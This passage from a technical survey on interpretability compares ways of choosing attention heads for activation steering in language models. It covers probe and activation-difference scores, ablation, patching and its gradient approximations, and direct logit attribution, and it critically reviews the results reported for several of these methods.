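| StoryCloze (story endings) | 65.1 | 71.9 | 79.8 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 50.9 | 52.9 | 53.0 |
| SST2 (sentiment) | 88.6 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 41.6 | 42.9 | 44.0 |

The ranking helped considerably on the first two tasks. On Winogrande and SST2, choosing elements at random already gave most of the improvement. Wang and colleagues also tried adding the mean difference at the selected elements, the edit that seems to suit the score best. This did worse on all five tasks than scaling random elements, though a strength that works for scaling may not work for addition.

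*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) uses activation differences to choose which heads should attend more to a highlighted part of the prompt. Its method, SEKA, edits the key vectors, which determine how much attention each token receives. In the tested models, several attention heads share one set of keys and values, known as a key-value head.

To score these heads, they put a sentence such as "The portfolio manager allocates capital across equities and bonds" after either a question it answers or an unrelated question about a climate model. They record the keys for the answer, here "capital", in both prompts. With $k_i^+$ and $k_i^-$ for the two keys of answer token $i$, the score is

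$$D_{\text{key}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert k_i^+ - k_i^- \rVert$$

SEKA edits only the key-value heads whose score reaches a threshold. The score is the average distance that a token's key moves between the contrastive inputs. A head whose keys move far, but in a different direction for each token, therefore scores high even though its difference-in-means vector is close to zero. This suits SEKA better than it would suit ITI, because SEKA amplifies a subspace of several directions, whereas ITI adds one fixed vector.

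Li, Niu and colleagues tune the threshold for each model and task, and the number of heads selected is sensitive to it. On Qwen3-8B, raising the threshold from 0.16 to 0.18 cut the number of selected heads from 58 to 31, out of 288 key-value heads. For Gemma-3-12B on a task about people's occupations, the tuned threshold was zero, which keeps every head.

One experiment tested the filter separately from the learned directions by replacing them with random ones and running the method with and without the filter. Across five models and five measures, the filtered version did better in 18 of 25 comparisons. On Qwen3-4B, accuracy on the occupation task was 86.6% with the filter and 71.8% without it. But the unfiltered version edits every head, so some of the benefit may come from editing fewer heads. A comparison with the same number of randomly selected heads would have shown whether the filter's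 choice of heads also mattered.

They also tried the filter in PASTA, an earlier method that rescales attention weights. PASTA normally picks heads by steering each one and measuring the result. This direct search gave the best result in 12 of the 25 comparisons, and one of two versions of the filter did so in the other 13. Having two versions gave the filter an advantage, so it at best tied with the direct search, but it took one or two minutes instead of about two hours.

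*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* reports the least favourable result. The researchers trained a model with 3 million parameters and 22 attention heads on arithmetic puzzles that require combining six numbers to reach a target, and backtracking when stuck. The model solved 71% of the puzzles. Probes on its activations predicted whether it would succeed, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the solution.

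The researchers then steered either the heads with the greatest separation between class means or randomly chosen heads, varying how many they steered. They tuned the steering strength for each selection on validation data and compared results on 512 test problems with and without steering. Neither way of choosing heads consistently improved the final answers or the model's next step. In a related test on 256 problems, no head intervention corrected more than five answers. Steering with the difference in means corrected five wrong answers but made four correct ones wrong.

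This is good evidence that separation does not guarantee a useful edit. It is weaker evidence against using separation to rank heads, because no ranking can find heads where steering works if there are none. There may have been none here, since even vectors trained directly to make correct answers more likely did not reliably help. Also, with only 22 heads to choose from, a random selection of any size shares many heads with the top-ranked selection of the same size.

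### Attention mass and selectivity

A related score compares attention weights instead of head outputs. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) studied three audio language models, each built on a text model. Each model received a recording of six speakers and had to describe what one of the speakers talked about. Without intervention, the models described the right speaker in 6% to 16% of trials, no better than guessing.

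Das asked about each speaker in turn and recorded how much attention every head paid to each segment of the recording from the last token of the prompt. Let $a_{qs}$ be a head's attention to segment $s$ when the question is about segment $q$. The two scores are

$$\text{mass} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{q} a_{qq} \qquad\qquad \text{selectivity} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{q} \frac{a_{qq}}{\sum_s a_{qs}}$$

Mass is high for any head that attends heavily to the audio, even if its attention doesn't depend on the question. Selectivity divides by the head's total attention to the audio, so it is high only if that attention depends on the question. The two measures differ much as raw and relative activation differences do.

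To steer, Das raised the chosen heads' attention scores for one speaker's segment and lowered them for the other five, using the top 100 heads from each ranking:

| Model | Heads in both top 100s | Right speaker, ranked by selectivity | Right speaker, ranked by mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 69 | 98.3% | 64.7% |
| SALMONN | 37 | 90.7% | 80.7% |
| Ultravox | 4 | 99.0% | 1.7% |

Das ran the same comparison in three vision settings, one with Qwen2-VL and two with Bunny, each using a different image layout. Selectivity found better heads for Qwen2-VL, and the two rankings were indistinguishable on both Bunny layouts. Overall, selectivity did better in four of six settings. Selectivity rankings also worked well when computed on the text models alone, from a written version of the task. Their top 100 heads steered the audio models to the right speaker in 81% to 95% of trials.

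The large gap on Ultravox may be due more to depth than to the score. The heads with the most mass were in layer 6 on average and the most selective ones in layer 23, and Das had no random control at the shallower depth. Part of the gap also comes from weighting all attention equally. When Das weighted attention by the size of the vectors each head passes on, the success rate of the mass ranking rose from 1.7% to 16–20%.

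Das also measured how much random controls vary, using ten random sets of 100 heads on Ultravox, drawn from the same layers as the selective heads. The random sets steered to the right speaker in 0.7% to 66.3% of trials, depending on the set, compared with 99.0% for the selective heads. Wang and colleagues give only one figure for random choice on each task, and their largest advantage over it was 7.9 points. If random sets varied as much in their experiment, another draw could have erased or doubled that advantage.

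## Ablation, patching and their gradient approximations

Ablation and patching test whether the model uses the information a head carries, which probe accuracy and activation differences do not. Testing one head at a time is slow, so many researchers use gradients to estimate the effects instead.

### What the edits measure

Let $M(x)$ be an output measure on the input $x$, such as the log-probability of a given response. Let $M(x \mid z \leftarrow c)$ be its value when the vector $c$ replaces one head's output. The scores are

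$$\text{zero ablation:}\quad M(x \mid z \leftarrow 0) - M(x)$$

$$\text{mean ablation:}\quad M(x \mid z \leftarrow \bar z) - M(x)$$

$$\text{indirect effect of patching:}\quad M(x \mid z \leftarrow z(x')) - M(x)$$

where $x'$ is the contrasting input. Researchers average each score over many inputs.

Suppose $x$ is "Talk in prose. What is time?", $x'$ is "Talk in verse. What is time?", and $M$ is the log-probability of the model's usual prose answer. The table gives the change in $M$ for three hypothetical heads, assuming that later layers rely on all of them.

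| The head's output | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the same on every prompt | Falls | No change | No change |
| Depends on the question but not the style | Falls | Falls | No change |
| Depends on the style | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Ablation measures whether the model's answer depends on the head, while patching measures whether the head carries the information that differs between the two prompts. The head in the last row is the one to steer for style, and only patching distinguishes it from the others.

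Measuring the difference in log-probability between two responses can make ablation more selective. Zeroing a head that keeps the text coherent lowers the log-probability of any sensible response, and taking the difference cancels much of this general damage. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues score heads by the log-probability of the whole verse response minus that of the whole prose response. Their formula omits the unpatched value $M(x)$, which doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every head. They also tried zero ablation, which needs no contrasting prompt but mostly led to weaker steering.

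A head's score also depends on which prompt receives the patch. Suppose either of two heads can make the model write in verse on its own. Patching one head's output from the verse prompt into the run on the prose prompt changes the style, so both heads score high. Patching one head's output from the prose prompt into the run on the verse prompt changes nothing, because the other head still works, so both score zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *AtP\** that the first direction tests whether a head's output is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and the second tests whether it is necessary. Steering usually tries to add a property that the input doesn't call for, so the sufficiency test is the closer match.

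Requiring a head to be necessary on its own is a demanding criterion. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed heads one at a time in an English-to-French translation model. Only eight of the encoder's 96 self-attention heads had a statistically significant effect on translation quality when removed individually, and in four of those cases quality improved.

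### How Todd and colleagues chose function-vector heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used the indirect effect to find heads that tell the model which task to do. Their prompts list a few examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and end with a new word. The model has to infer the task from the examples. The selection works as follows:

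1. For each task $t$, average each head's output at the last token over many such prompts. Call the average $\bar z_t$.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with $\bar z_t$, and measure the rise in the probability of the right answer.
4. Average the rise over prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the highest averages.

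Writing $\tilde p$ for a shuffled prompt and $y$ for its right answer, the average indirect effect of a head is

$$\text{AIE} = \operatorname*{mean}_{t,\,\tilde p}\Big[P(y \mid \tilde p,\; z \leftarrow \bar z_t) - P(y \mid \tilde p)\Big]$$

Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, 20 of the 1,024 in Llama 2 7B, and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. They did not use a threshold on a head's effect to set these numbers, which grow roughly in line with model size. In GPT-J, the chosen heads are mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples.

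This score separates heads far better than probe accuracy did in RealControlBench, where hundreds of heads tied at 100%. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that average indirect effects cluster at zero with a long right tail, so only a few heads have a measurable effect.

Patching in a head's average output over a task's prompts also makes the scoring test more like steering. The average keeps only what the outputs have in common, which is all a fixed steering vector can supply. A patch from a single prompt would also carry details of that prompt, such as the particular words in its examples.

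Because the output is measured as a probability, the average gives most weight to prompts on which the model was already undecided. Raising the right answer's logit by 1 lifts its probability from 50% to 73%, but from 1% to only about 2.7%. Log-probabilities or logit differences would weight the prompts differently and might change the ranking of the heads.

Todd and colleagues combined the chosen heads into a single intervention. They added up the heads' mean contributions to the residual stream and inserted the sum, called the function vector, about a third of the way through the model. On prompts with no examples, this raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average residual stream at one layer instead raised it to only 9.5%. The chosen heads evidently carry much of what the model needs to start the task. The comparison does not isolate the effect of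 ranking the heads, though, because the function vector also combines outputs from several layers.

### Scoring heads by trying the edit

The output measure can be anything computed from the model's answers, such as task accuracy or the model's uncertainty. PASTA, the attention-rescaling method compared with SEKA above, steers one head at a time and ranks the heads by the resulting task accuracy.

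The edit used to rank the heads is the same one that PASTA later applies, which avoids a mismatch that affects every other score in this section. But accuracy is a coarse measure. On 500 questions it changes in steps of 0.2 percentage points, so distinguishing heads with small effects takes many examples. The ranking also holds only for that edit, so a researcher who wants to add vectors instead of rescaling attention has to rank the heads again.

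### Attribution patching

Exact patching takes a separate forward pass for every head and every pair of prompts. With 1,024 heads and 100 pairs, that is more than 100,000 passes. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch.

Fix the input $x$ and treat the output measure as a function $M(z)$ of one head's output, with the later layers recomputing as $z$ changes. Patching moves $z$ to $z' = z(x')$. The first-order Taylor expansion around $z$ is

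$$M(z') \approx M(z) + \nabla_z M(z) \cdot (z' - z)$$

Subtracting $M(z)$ gives the estimated indirect effect:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \nabla_z M(z_{\text{original}}) \cdot (z_{\text{contrast}} - z_{\text{original}})$$

If the patch covers several token positions, the estimate is the sum of the dot products at those positions.

Two forward passes, one on the original prompt and one on the contrasting prompt, record the outputs of all the heads. One backward pass from $M$ then gives the gradients for all of them. Each pair therefore requires three passes, however many heads the model has, so the 100 pairs above require 300.

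Attribution patching should subtract the activation being replaced from the one patched in, and take the gradient on the run being patched. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) patches outputs from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted one, so it subtracts the corrupted activation from the clean one and takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues print the formula with $z_{\text{orig}} - z_{\text{contrast}}$, which reverses the sign. As printed, it gives the lowest scores to the heads that most promote the contrasting response, so the top K would be the worst choices. Their results with attribution patching are close to those with exact patching, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

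The raw activation difference in the previous section measures how far a head's output moves between contrasting inputs. Attribution patching counts only the movement along the gradient, which is the part that affects the answer. If the gradient were the same on every input, the average estimate would be $\nabla_z M \cdot v$, where $v$ is the difference-in-means vector. This is also the first-order effect of steering with $v$ at strength 1.

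Weighting by the gradient also corrects for the arbitrary scale of a head's outputs. If rescaling multiplies the activation difference by ten, it divides the gradient by ten, so the estimate stays the same.

### Gradient times activation

Zero ablation has a similar estimate. Its new value is the zero vector, so the step is $0 - z = -z$ and

$$M(0) - M(z) \approx -\,\nabla_z M(z) \cdot z$$

This is the negative of gradient times activation. It needs no contrasting input, and one forward and one backward pass give the estimate for every head. For mean ablation the step is $\bar z - z$.

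Michel and colleagues reached the same quantity by another route. They multiply each head's output by a mask variable $\xi$, which is 1 in the normal model and 0 when the head is gone, and measure how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to it. By the chain rule, the derivative of $\mathcal{L}(\xi z)$ with respect to $\xi$ at $\xi = 1$ is $\nabla_z \mathcal{L} \cdot z$. Their head-importance score is the average size of this derivative:

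$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\,\big|\, z(x) \cdot \nabla_z \mathcal{L}(x) \,\big|$$

They then normalised the scores within each layer and removed heads starting with the lowest $I_h$. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT, an older text-classification model, without a noticeable loss in performance.

Pruning by $I_h$, a gradient estimate, worked better than pruning by the measured effect of removing each head. This result is weak evidence about the accuracy of the gradient, because the two rankings also use different metrics and combine examples differently. The measured effect is the net change in translation quality or accuracy over a test set, so gains on some examples offset losses on others. $I_h$ uses the loss and takes the absolute value on each example, so gains and losses don't cancel.

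The absolute value suits pruning better than steering. A head that makes the answer more truthful on half the questions and less truthful on the rest gets a high $I_h$, and deleting it would disturb the model on all of them. But steering it in the same direction on every question could do as much harm as good. A signed average would give that head a score near zero.

The score takes little compute to calculate, so it is still used for large models. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) applied it to the heads of a model with 66 billion parameters. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), a paper on pruning, notes that two heads with very different attention patterns can get similar scores if their outputs are similar, so it combines the score with a measure of how widely each head spreads its attention.

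### Where the linear estimate fails

A gradient describes the response to a very small change, but a patch is often a large change. Kramár and colleagues studied two ways this mismatch makes attribution patching miss important components.

When attention is saturated, a gradient-based estimate of a patch's effect can be far too small. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and the first token's attention score exceeds the second's by $s = 6$. The softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.998, and the derivative of that weight with respect to $s$ is only 0.0025. If a patch to the head's query changes $s$ to −2, the weight falls to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The linear estimate is $-8 \times 0.0025 = -0.02$, more than forty times too small. The estimate can also be too large. At $s = 0$ the derivative is 0.25, so the estimate for a rise of 8 in $s$ is 2, although the weight can rise by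 at most 0.5.

Their remedy, the QK fix, computes the softmax exactly. It calculates the attention weights produced by the patched query or key, subtracts the original weights, and multiplies the difference by the gradient with respect to the attention weights. Only the computation after the softmax is still approximated. Applying the fix to all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

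Cancellation is harder to detect. A component can affect the answer directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that respond to it. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues use GradDrop to reduce such cancellations. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then sums the absolute values of the $L$ estimates and divides by $L - 1$, because blocking a component's own layer always gives zero. In the example, suppose the model has 32 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, blocking the component's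 own layer gives 0, and the other 30 passes give 0.01 each. The score is $1.30 / 31 \approx 0.04$, which is still below the true 0.10 but is about four times the original estimate and may be enough to shortlist the component.

Attribution patching with both changes is called AtP\*. In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, many of the missed attention components were queries and keys, and the QK fix recovered most of them. GradDrop helped mainly on single prompt pairs. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so averaging over many pairs already removes much of the problem.

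These results apply only partly to choosing heads for steering. The head output $z$ comes after the head's own softmax, so the QK fix does not change its score. Saturation in later layers can still distort the estimate, because $z$ feeds the queries and keys of heads there, but the fix does not correct this. For scores on $z$ averaged over many prompts, plain attribution patching may therefore do almost as well as AtP\*.

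Kramár and colleagues also judged the methods by how much computation they need to find the components with the largest true effects, when exact patching checks each candidate in order of its estimated effect. This check reveals any component whose effect was overestimated. They tested only the ranks and present no evidence on how close the estimated sizes are to the true ones. A steering method that edits the top K heads without checking them can include overestimated heads. Checking the top 100 heads with exact patching takes only 100 forward passes per pair, about a tenth of what all 1,024 would need.

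### How close the estimates come

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports the correlation between the estimated and true effects of patching whole attention layers. The test used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The correlation was 0.98 for GPT-2 Small and 0.93 for Qwen2-0.5B, but only 0.46 for GPT-2 Large and 0.40 for Qwen2-7B.

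RelP changes the backward pass to treat some nonlinear steps as linear. For example, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by its standard deviation, which RelP treats as a constant. RelP takes no more computation than attribution patching and raised the correlation to 0.97 on GPT-2 Large, though only to 0.57 on Qwen2-7B. On the smallest GPT-2, it did slightly worse than the ordinary gradient.

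Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested the estimates on the outputs $z$ of individual heads. They also derived the main source of error. With $\delta = z' - z$, the second-order expansion is

$$M(z + \delta) - M(z) \approx \nabla_z M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to $z$. Attribution patching drops the last term, which quadruples when the patch doubles in size. One can compute $H\delta$ without building $H$, by differentiating $\nabla_z M \cdot \delta$ once more, so adding the term makes the whole calculation about three times as expensive. For large patches, Zhang and Wang split the path from $z$ to $z'$ into several steps and correct each one.

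They took the five heads with the largest true effects on each prompt and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table's last column gives the share of those five heads that were also in attribution patching's top five. "Names" is the task with Mary and John, and "facts" asks the model to complete factual statements.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Top five found by attribution patching |
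|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18% | 12% | 3% | 88% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22% | 47% | 18% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 20% | 8% | 4% | 78% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 69% | 66% | 64% | 31% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 52% | 43% | 41% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53% | 50% | 49% | 46% |

Attribution patching found about four of the five most important heads on the names task, but about two of the five on the factual statements. Choosing the top few heads from one prompt would therefore often miss important ones, although averaging over prompts, as most selection methods do, should remove some of the error.

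The figures for facts may make attribution patching look less accurate than it is. Zhang and Wang also ran integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path from $z$ to $z'$ and converges to the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows. With ten steps, its error on Gemma-2-2B was still 41%. Either the output measure changes very sharply along the path, or something other than curvature adds to the error on those prompts.

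Errors in attribution patching can affect which heads are selected. For example, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 ranks 7th by true effect on the names task, but attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. A method that kept the top 20 would miss it. The one-step correction moves it up to 12th.

To find such heads without exact patching, Zhang and Wang compare the dropped term with the estimate:

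$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla_z M \cdot \delta|}$$

A value of $\tilde R$ near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. They suggest rechecking components with $\tilde R$ above about 0.3, and the head in layer 4 scored 1.32. On Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the components it flagged were off by that much, so it is better for choosing which components to recheck than for deciding which estimates are wrong.

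They also compared their correction with earlier fixes. In a small test on Pythia-410M's heads, the error was 4.4% with plain attribution patching, 2.9% with their own reimplementation of AtP\*, and 1.0% with their second-order correction. In most of their larger tests, the method from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) was less accurate than plain attribution patching. But that method aims to estimate the joint effect of changing several attention scores, so comparing it with single-head patching is a poor way to judge it.

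Exact patching on a few prompts can also correct the estimates on the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that gradient estimates tend to be wrong for the same heads, and in the same direction, on every prompt of a task. They measured a head's average error on calibration prompts and added it to the head's average estimate over new prompts. On factual statements, this cut the error in the averages by 75% to 79% in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, with measurements of only 13% to 18% of the heads.

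The correction can increase the error, and on the names task with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it did so by 52%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to measuring each head mainly on prompts where its estimated effect was large, which are not typical of the other prompts. More importantly for selection, the corrected averages did not reliably recover more of the ten most important heads, even where the total error fell sharply. The order near the top may already have been right, in which case more accurate estimates would select the same heads.

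### From patching to steering

Kramár and colleagues suggest that AtP\* could find places to steer where an edit would disturb the rest of the model less, but they did not test this. Patching and steering differ in both the size and the direction of the change they make.

Patching replaces a head's output with one the head produces on another input. Steering often shifts the output much further. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues added the difference-in-means vector at strengths up to 10, where strength 1 equals the average shift in patching. ITI moved each head's output fifteen standard deviations along its steering direction. A head's output would almost never be that far out on a real input, so neither exact patching nor the gradient measures how later layers respond there.

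For the gradient, the second-order expansion gives a rough idea of the problem. Multiplying the step $\delta$ by $\alpha$ multiplies the linear estimate by $\alpha$ and the dropped term by $\alpha^2$, so the relative error becomes approximately

$$\frac{\alpha^2\,|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,\alpha\,|\nabla_z M \cdot \delta|} = \alpha \tilde R$$

For a head with $\tilde R = 0.1$, well within Zhang and Wang's limit for a trustworthy estimate, the dropped term is as large as the estimate at strength 10. If it has the opposite sign, it could cancel the predicted effect. This calculation is optimistic because it ignores the higher-order terms, which grow even faster. On Pythia-410M's names task, some ordinary patches were already too large for the second-order expansion, and the one-step correction more than doubled the error.

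A strong edit can change how the heads rank. A head that acts on a saturated softmax in a later layer may have almost no gradient and no patching effect, yet change the answer abruptly once a steering vector pushes the softmax out of saturation. Another head may rank first because small changes to it have a large effect, but that effect may stop growing well before the edit reaches its planned strength.

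The direction of the change can differ even at strength 1. Patching uses a new difference $z' - z$ for each pair of prompts, while steering adds the same $v$ every time. In the names task, suppose a head copies the right name, and each contrasting prompt replaces that name with another. The patch from "Mary" to "John" and the patch from "John" to "Mary" both have large effects, so the head ranks near the top. But the two differences point in opposite directions and cancel when averaged, which leaves $v$ close to zero. Patching with the mean output over the contrasting prompts, as Todd and colleagues do for each task, would reveal this problem, because averaging removes the information about individual names.

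A more direct check is to apply the steering vector to one head at a time, at the strength planned for the final intervention, and measure the effect on the answer. For a shortlist of 100 heads from attribution patching, this takes 100 forward passes per prompt, the same number as checking the estimates by exact patching.

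## How strongly a head writes a concept into the output

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* also found no gain from steering the heads with the most accurate probes in a Llama model, although the best head's probe reached 78.5% accuracy on validation data. Other scores rank heads by what they write into the output. These scores need no classifier or patching, because the model's own weights can convert a head's output into logits.

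### Direct logit attribution

Let $w_y$ be the row of the unembedding matrix for token $y$. The token's logit is the dot product of $w_y$ with the final residual stream, which is the sum of everything that the heads and feed-forward blocks have added to it. The logit is therefore a sum as well, and one head's share of it is

$$\text{DLA}_y(l,h) = w_y^\top\, W_O^{l,h} z^{l,h}$$

This is direct logit attribution (DLA). To compare two answers, researchers replace $w_y$ with the difference between their unembedding rows. If a head contributes 2 to the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", it multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by $e^2$, or about 7. The model normalises the final residual stream, but researchers usually ignore this step or treat its scaling factor as a constant.

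DLA is gradient times activation with the gradient blocked through every later layer. For the earlier example component, with a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, DLA would be 1.00, although the total effect is 0.10. Like attribution patching, DLA doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of $z$.

A head's direct path to the output sometimes explains its effect well. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies direct logit attribution (DLA) to a model that places digits in a grid. One head lowers the logits of digits already present in a column. Mean ablation of that head shifted the target logits by 1.43 and the control logits by only −0.17, which fits the attribution.

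### When the direct path misleads

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found errors in both directions. They studied solutions to mathematics problems in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign. They calculated each head's direct contribution to the wrong sign's lead, which is the logit of the wrong sign minus that of the right one. They then zeroed selected heads one at a time. If later layers' outputs did not change, zeroing a head would lower the lead by exactly that head's direct contribution.

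In Phi-4, the top head contributed 2.89 logits to the wrong sign on determinant problems, more than any feed-forward block. Zeroing it lowered that sign's lead by only 0.46, and the effect vanished when Agarwal and colleagues repeated the test. In Gemma-3-27B, the late heads contributed about zero logits directly, yet on integration problems, zeroing one head in layer 60 lowered the lead by 1.01, and zeroing another raised it by 1.36. The effects were about half as large on new problems. These heads act through the feed-forward blocks after them, so even a head near the end of a network can affect the output mainly indirectly.

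Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, traced one cause of inflated scores. In a four-layer model, they found that six third-layer heads largely erase the output of one first-layer head by reading it and writing its negative. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the first-layer head's DLA score indicates that it promotes "bottom" over "top". But the score stayed the same when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head was not using the sentence to choose the word.

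Erasure could weaken steering as well as inflate a score. Only 12% of the first-layer head's output remained in the residual stream after the third layer's attention heads. When Janiak and colleagues stopped the erasing heads from reading that output, 91% remained. The erasing heads evidently respond to what the earlier head writes, so they might also remove part of a steering vector added to that head's output. This example involves a single head in a very small model, and it is unclear how common such erasure is in large models.

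The more serious objection to choosing heads by DLA is that it can miss heads the model depends on. An early head may write information that later layers must process before it affects any word, and such a head scores near zero however important it is. The early-middle heads that Todd and colleagues found by patching are probably an example, because the task they specify has to be combined with the input word before it favours any particular answer.

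### A test on conflicting instructions

In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used DLA to choose heads, then compared the results with those from applying the same edit to heads chosen by other methods. Their prompts contain two conflicting instructions, such as a system message that requires English and a user message that requires French. The model should obey the system message but usually obeys the user.

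A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so its direct contribution to a logit splits into one term per token. For the token $y$ that the model is about to produce, the contribution of a set of tokens $S$ through one head is

$$\phi_S = \sum_{j \in S} w_y^\top\, W_O^{l,h} A_{ij} W_V\, x_j$$

The V-Steer method selects the heads in which the user's instruction contributes more to $y$ than the system's instruction does. It multiplies the value vectors of the system's instruction in those heads by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25. It selects heads separately for each prompt, using a single forward pass. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four prompt formats. An output counts as collapsed if it repeats the same five-word sequence more than twice.

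| Heads edited | Obeys the system message | Collapsed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – |
| Selected by DLA | 82.0% | 0.02% |
| Selected by gradient times activation | 82.4% | 0.02% |
| All heads | 83.0% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 61.6% | 0.35% |
| Only the heads that DLA rejected | 9.8% | 0.38% |

Gradient times activation includes effects through later layers, but on this task it did no better than DLA, which ignores them. This may be because the first word of the answer often shows which instruction the model followed, and the direct path matters most for that word.

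The rejected heads' poor result shows that the sign of the score is informative. In those heads, the system's instruction supports the unwanted token about as much as the user's does, or more, so boosting it there can worsen the result. The random half contains both kinds of head and scores in between, but Zeng and colleagues did not match its size to DLA's selection.

Editing every head worked slightly better than editing the selected ones, so on this task the main benefit of selection was fewer collapsed outputs, which were rare anyway. V-Steer's selection may also be large, because it edits a whole key-value head if any attention head sharing it qualifies.

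### Scoring the edit

DLA measures what a head already writes. A steering method adds something else, so Dutta and colleagues score what the edit would write. Their method, COMPASS, works as follows:

1. Ask the model to answer mathematics problems without showing any working, and grade the answers.
2. For each head, calculate the unit difference-in-means vector $\theta$ between correctly and incorrectly answered problems, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ along it. One unit of steering strength then adds $\delta = W_O^{l,h}\sigma\theta$ to the residual stream.
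3. Record how often each token comes first in correct answers, $p_+$, and in incorrect answers, $p_-$.
4. Score each head by the inner product of $\delta$ with the direction that separates the two sets of first tokens.

With $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix, that direction is $u = W_U^\top(p_+ - p_-)$ and the score is

$$s(l,h) = \langle u, \delta \rangle = (p_+ - p_-)^\top\, W_U\, W_O^{l,h}\,\sigma\theta$$

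$W_U\delta$ gives the edit's direct effect on each logit. The score is the average effect over the tokens that start correct answers minus the average effect over the tokens that start incorrect ones. Suppose "To" starts 60% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, and "$" starts 20% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones. An edit that raises the logit of "To" by 0.5 and lowers that of "$" by 0.1 scores $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.24$.

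In an example that Dutta and colleagues plot, correct answers most often start with the token "To" and incorrect ones with "$". "To" typically starts a sentence such as "To find the total milk collected, we need to calculate...", so the edit seems to work largely by making the model write out a short derivation. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, steering eight heads brought Llama-3.1-8B to 83.7%, about the same as asking it to reason step by step (83.4%).

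| Model and benchmark | No steering | ITI | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.8% | 73.8% | 83.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.4% | 23.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.2% | 71.9% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 55.2% | 30.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B, GSM8K | 49.4% | 22.3% | 88.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B, MATH-500 | 68.4% | 30.3% | 79.8% |

The large gaps between COMPASS and ITI do not isolate the effect of the score. ITI could take its eight heads from any layer, while Dutta and colleagues confined COMPASS to a band of late layers that they tuned together with the steering strength. The steering direction may also have differed. They write in the main text that ITI steers along the probe's direction, but in the appendix that it uses the same difference in means as COMPASS.

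Their comparison with random heads is cleaner. On MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B, they kept the layers, the number of heads and the strength $\alpha$ the same:

| Heads | Direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 40.8% |
| Top eight by score | Difference in means | 45.0% |
| Random eight from the same layers | Difference in means | 41.1% |
| Top eight by score | Random | 39.7% |

Steering the selected heads raised accuracy by 4.2 points, compared with almost no gain for the random ones. This is one of the few tests of a head score against random heads from the same layers, but the evidence is modest. The two selections differ by about 20 of 500 problems, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. The unsteered baseline also differs by 1.6 points between the main results (42.4%) and this test (40.8%), which is more than a third of the gain.

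Keeping $\alpha$ fixed also favoured the selected heads. The score grows with the length of $\delta$, so high-scoring heads tend to add larger vectors to the residual stream at the same $\alpha$. Some of their advantage could come from the size of those vectors. Dutta and colleagues corrected for this when they compared bands of layers, by matching the total length of the added vectors, but they did not do so for the random heads.

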